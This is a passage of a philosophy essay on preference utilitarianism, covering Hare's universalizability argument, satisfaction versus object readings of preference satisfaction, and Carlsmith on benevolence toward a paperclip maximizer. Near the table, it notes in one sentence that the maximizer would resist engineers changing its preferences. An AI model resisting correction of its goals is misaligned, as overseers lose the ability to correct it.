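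Persson suggested that the lecturer should pretend not to know which of the three people he is, and treat each possibility as equally likely. Cycling then has an expected value of (4 − 3 − 2)/3, or −1/3, so he should drive. But Persson recognised that this fits poorly with Hare's project, because Hare wanted us to form preferences using all the relevant information. Rabinowicz also objected that if we reach a conclusion by pretending, we only pretend to accept it.

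Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed in 1996 that the deliberator should make his preferences uniform by changing them as little as possible. The driver begins with +5 for the actual case and −2 for the imagined one, and needs one number for both. Suppose we measure a revision by squaring each change and adding the squares. Settling on 0 gives 25 + 4 = 29. Settling on the average, +1.5, gives 12.25 + 12.25 = 24.5, the lowest possible total, so he moves the bicycle. If he begins with +5 and −8, the average is −1.5 and he leaves it. The average minimises the total however many people are involved, so the method gives the same results as preference utilitarianism.

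The answer depends on the squaring, though. If we add up the changes without squaring them, every number from −2 to +5 gives the same total, 7, and the method no longer determines what the driver should do. Squaring makes one large change count for more than several small ones, which looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians aren't supposed to have. Rabinowicz admits that he can't explain why this measure in particular yields the utilitarian answer. He also doubts that we have the same reason to be conservative about preferences as about beliefs. When I abandon a belief, I give up something I take to be true, but a preference may not be true or false.

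Daniel Elstein suggested a repair closer to Hare's argument. The lecturer first turns *each* preference into a universal prescription that other prescriptions can outweigh. He then holds all three prescriptions for every situation, and they add up to −1 each time. Rabinowicz finds this less question-begging than his own proposal, but doesn't know what entitles the lecturer to universalise each preference before weighing them.

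Zeno Vendler denied that there was a gap. He thought that a driver who imagines being the owner pictures the same situation from another perspective. In terms of centred worlds, the world stays the same and only the centre moves. The preferences would then concern the same bicycle on the same street, so they would conflict. But Rabinowicz points out that this undermines conditional reflection, whose appeal depends on concern for oneself. If the driver is concerned about the particular person he is, he needn't have the same concern for somebody else when the centre moves to them.

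Hare therefore faces a dilemma. If the imagined case is a different situation, the preferences don't conflict without further assumptions. If it's the same situation, the driver has no clear reason to acquire the second preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, posterity is unlikely to accept that his theory is logically valid. Daskal defends a more modest argument of the same kind, which constrains our moral judgements but doesn't establish utilitarianism on its own.

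Even if one of the repairs succeeds, understanding the owner isn't enough to make the driver leave her bicycle alone. He must also want to make a moral judgement. A driver who says "I'm not asking what I ought to do, I'm just parking" can have the conditional preference without acting on it. In *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, Elstein (2013) tries to rule out this response by arguing that universalizability comes from being an agent at all, not merely from moral words that someone might decline to use. That is a much larger claim than one about what it takes to understand a desire.

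### The paperclips or the satisfaction?

Someone who already accepts that everyone's preferences count can skip Hare's argument, but they still have to decide what is valuable when an agent gets what it wants. If we want the rainforest to survive for its own sake, the valuable thing could be that our preference is satisfied or that the rainforest survives. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) debate these two readings of preference utilitarianism in *Value Based on Preferences*. Österberg defends the first, the *satisfaction* reading, and Rabinowicz defends the second, the *object* reading.

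They connect each reading with a different moral attitude. A benevolent spectator stands back from his own concerns and wishes other people well, which doesn't require him to want what they want. A participant identifies with other people and takes over their preferences, much as Hare's driver does, so the things they want start to seem attractive to him in themselves. A spectator wants the maximizer to have its paperclips, while a participant wants there to be paperclips.

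The ranking of some outcomes also depends on the reading. For the table, we assume that the maximizer exists, wants paperclips to exist whether or not anyone wants them, and is the only agent whose preferences count.

| Outcome | Satisfaction reading | Object reading |
|---|---|---|
| The maximizer gets a million more paperclips | Good, because it has what it wants | Good, because there are more paperclips |
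| Engineers alter it so that it wants things exactly as they are | Good, judged by the preference it ends up with | No improvement |
| Nobody ever built the maximizer, and there are a million paperclips anyway | No value, because nobody there wanted them | Good, because the actual maximizer wants paperclips even in that case |

The second row uses a distinction from Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. We can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it, or by changing the preference to fit the facts. Zinke thinks the second method sometimes seems morally right. But the current maximizer would resist the engineers, because changing its preference would mean fewer paperclips. A defender of the satisfaction reading could count that current preference as well, but would then need a rule for weighing an agent's current preferences against those it might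 be given.

Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, argues that the satisfaction reading misdescribes what motivates us. Someone curious about the theory of relativity wants to understand it, and may not care about having a wish fulfilled. He borrows another argument from Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher. If our only preference were that our preferences be satisfied, we'd have nothing to satisfy. The satisfaction reading therefore works only if people continue to care about things like rainforests and physics, even though it implies that those things have no value in themselves. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) similarly ask why the spectator should care that people get what they want if he cares nothing for the things they want.

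A stranger consequence of the object reading, shown in the last row of the table, is that agents' actual preferences determine what is valuable in every possible world, including worlds where nobody has those preferences. Rabinowicz compares this with the length of an umbrella. A standard fixes what "one metre" means, but if the standard had been longer, a one-metre umbrella would still have been one metre long. Yudkowsky's rigid "should" works in much the same way.

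McNaughton and Garrard object that this isn't utilitarianism, because a world with no preferences to satisfy could still be valuable. Van Roojen (1996) adds that it could imply anti-utilitarian choices when we consider people whose desires differ from the actual ones. Imagine a town where everybody hates paperclips. On the object reading, with the actual maximizer's preference as its only basis, we should fill the town with them. Rabinowicz replies that the participant's attitude is clearly utilitarian in character, and that the border between a theory of what value is and a list of valuable things isn't sharp. This reply gives more support to calling the view utilitarian than to filling the town with paperclips.

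Sympathy doesn't require us to accept the object reading either. McNaughton and Garrard suggest that someone who sympathises with another person may share their feelings without seeing what they want as valuable. If the maximizer could be miserable about a shortage of wire, we could share its misery and still see no value in paperclips.

Taking over preferences also raises John Rawls's objection that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons, because it adds up everyone's desires as if they belonged to one individual. Rabinowicz replies that the stronger desire doesn't always settle conflicts within one person either. Someone torn between ambition and loyalty to a friend can't simply add up the two. This reply may defend the participant against Rawls's objection, but it would undermine Hare's fourth step. If the owner's preference remains a separate consideration in the driver's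 mind, comparing 5 with 2 doesn't settle whether to move the bicycle.

### A Christmas present for the maximizer

A describer might want to help the maximizer, nicknamed Clippy, without taking on her goal. Suppose we're choosing her a Christmas present. We could have a distant factory make a thousand paperclips that she'll never hear about or, if she can feel pleasure, give her an hour of it. She would prefer the paperclips, but it's hard to see how they'd benefit *her*.

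Joe Carlsmith separates the two ideas by imagining two tables that score every possible world for each agent. In one, the scores show how much the agent would want that world on reflection. In the other, they show how good that world is *for* the agent. The tables look alike, but the scores differ for anyone who isn't entirely selfish, such as Walter, who wants the print run in Peru even if it costs him money. The second table may not matter to Clippy, since she isn't making paperclips for herself or for anyone else.

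An outsider can fill in the first table by finding out what Clippy wants. Carlsmith argues that filling in the second requires deciding what counts as good for her, and on the subjectivist view he is examining, no fact independent of our own values settles that. Benevolence can then become a way of imposing our will on others. In his example, Sally wants pleasure for Sally, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. A benefactor can give them five units of pleasure each or give Sally nine. If he thinks only pleasure is good for people, he'll choose the first option because it totals ten, although Bob and Sally would both choose the second. Carlsmith says he would be similarly annoyed if someone who could improve humanity's chance of creating a utopia bought him a luxury cruise instead.

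We could avoid this by always giving agents what they want most, and Carlsmith feels the attraction of doing so. He'd happily put an extra tennis ball in a faraway box for a man who longs for the number of balls in it to be even, and make a few paperclips for a Clippy who lies awake hoping for more. He finds it much harder to sympathise with a Clippy that has no consciousness or emotion and is really just a mobile factory. Yet if only preferences count, it's unclear why consciousness should matter.

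The policy also has an odd implication for whether to build Clippy. She wants paperclips to exist but has no wish to exist herself. If the metal in her body would make more paperclips than she could produce in her lifetime, we'd serve her wishes best by making paperclips from that metal instead of building her. But if preferences count even in worlds where the agent never exists, we'd also have to consider the preferences of every other agent we might have built, and there are possible agents with every conceivable goal.

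A further problem is that if enough maximizers lived in distant star systems, maximising the satisfaction of preferences would mean building paperclip factories instead of saving human lives, even if the maximizers never learned of it. If enough sadists wanted someone to suffer in a desert they'd never see, it would mean arranging the suffering. Carlsmith refuses in both cases. He accepts that his benevolence will partly reflect his own idea of what makes a life good, and compares himself to Johnny Appleseed, who planted apple trees across America whether or not people would have preferred cherries. He would still go a long way towards helping others on their own terms, especially those he already shares a world with. For example, he might give Clippy paperclips for Christmas, but not the steel needed for hospital beds.
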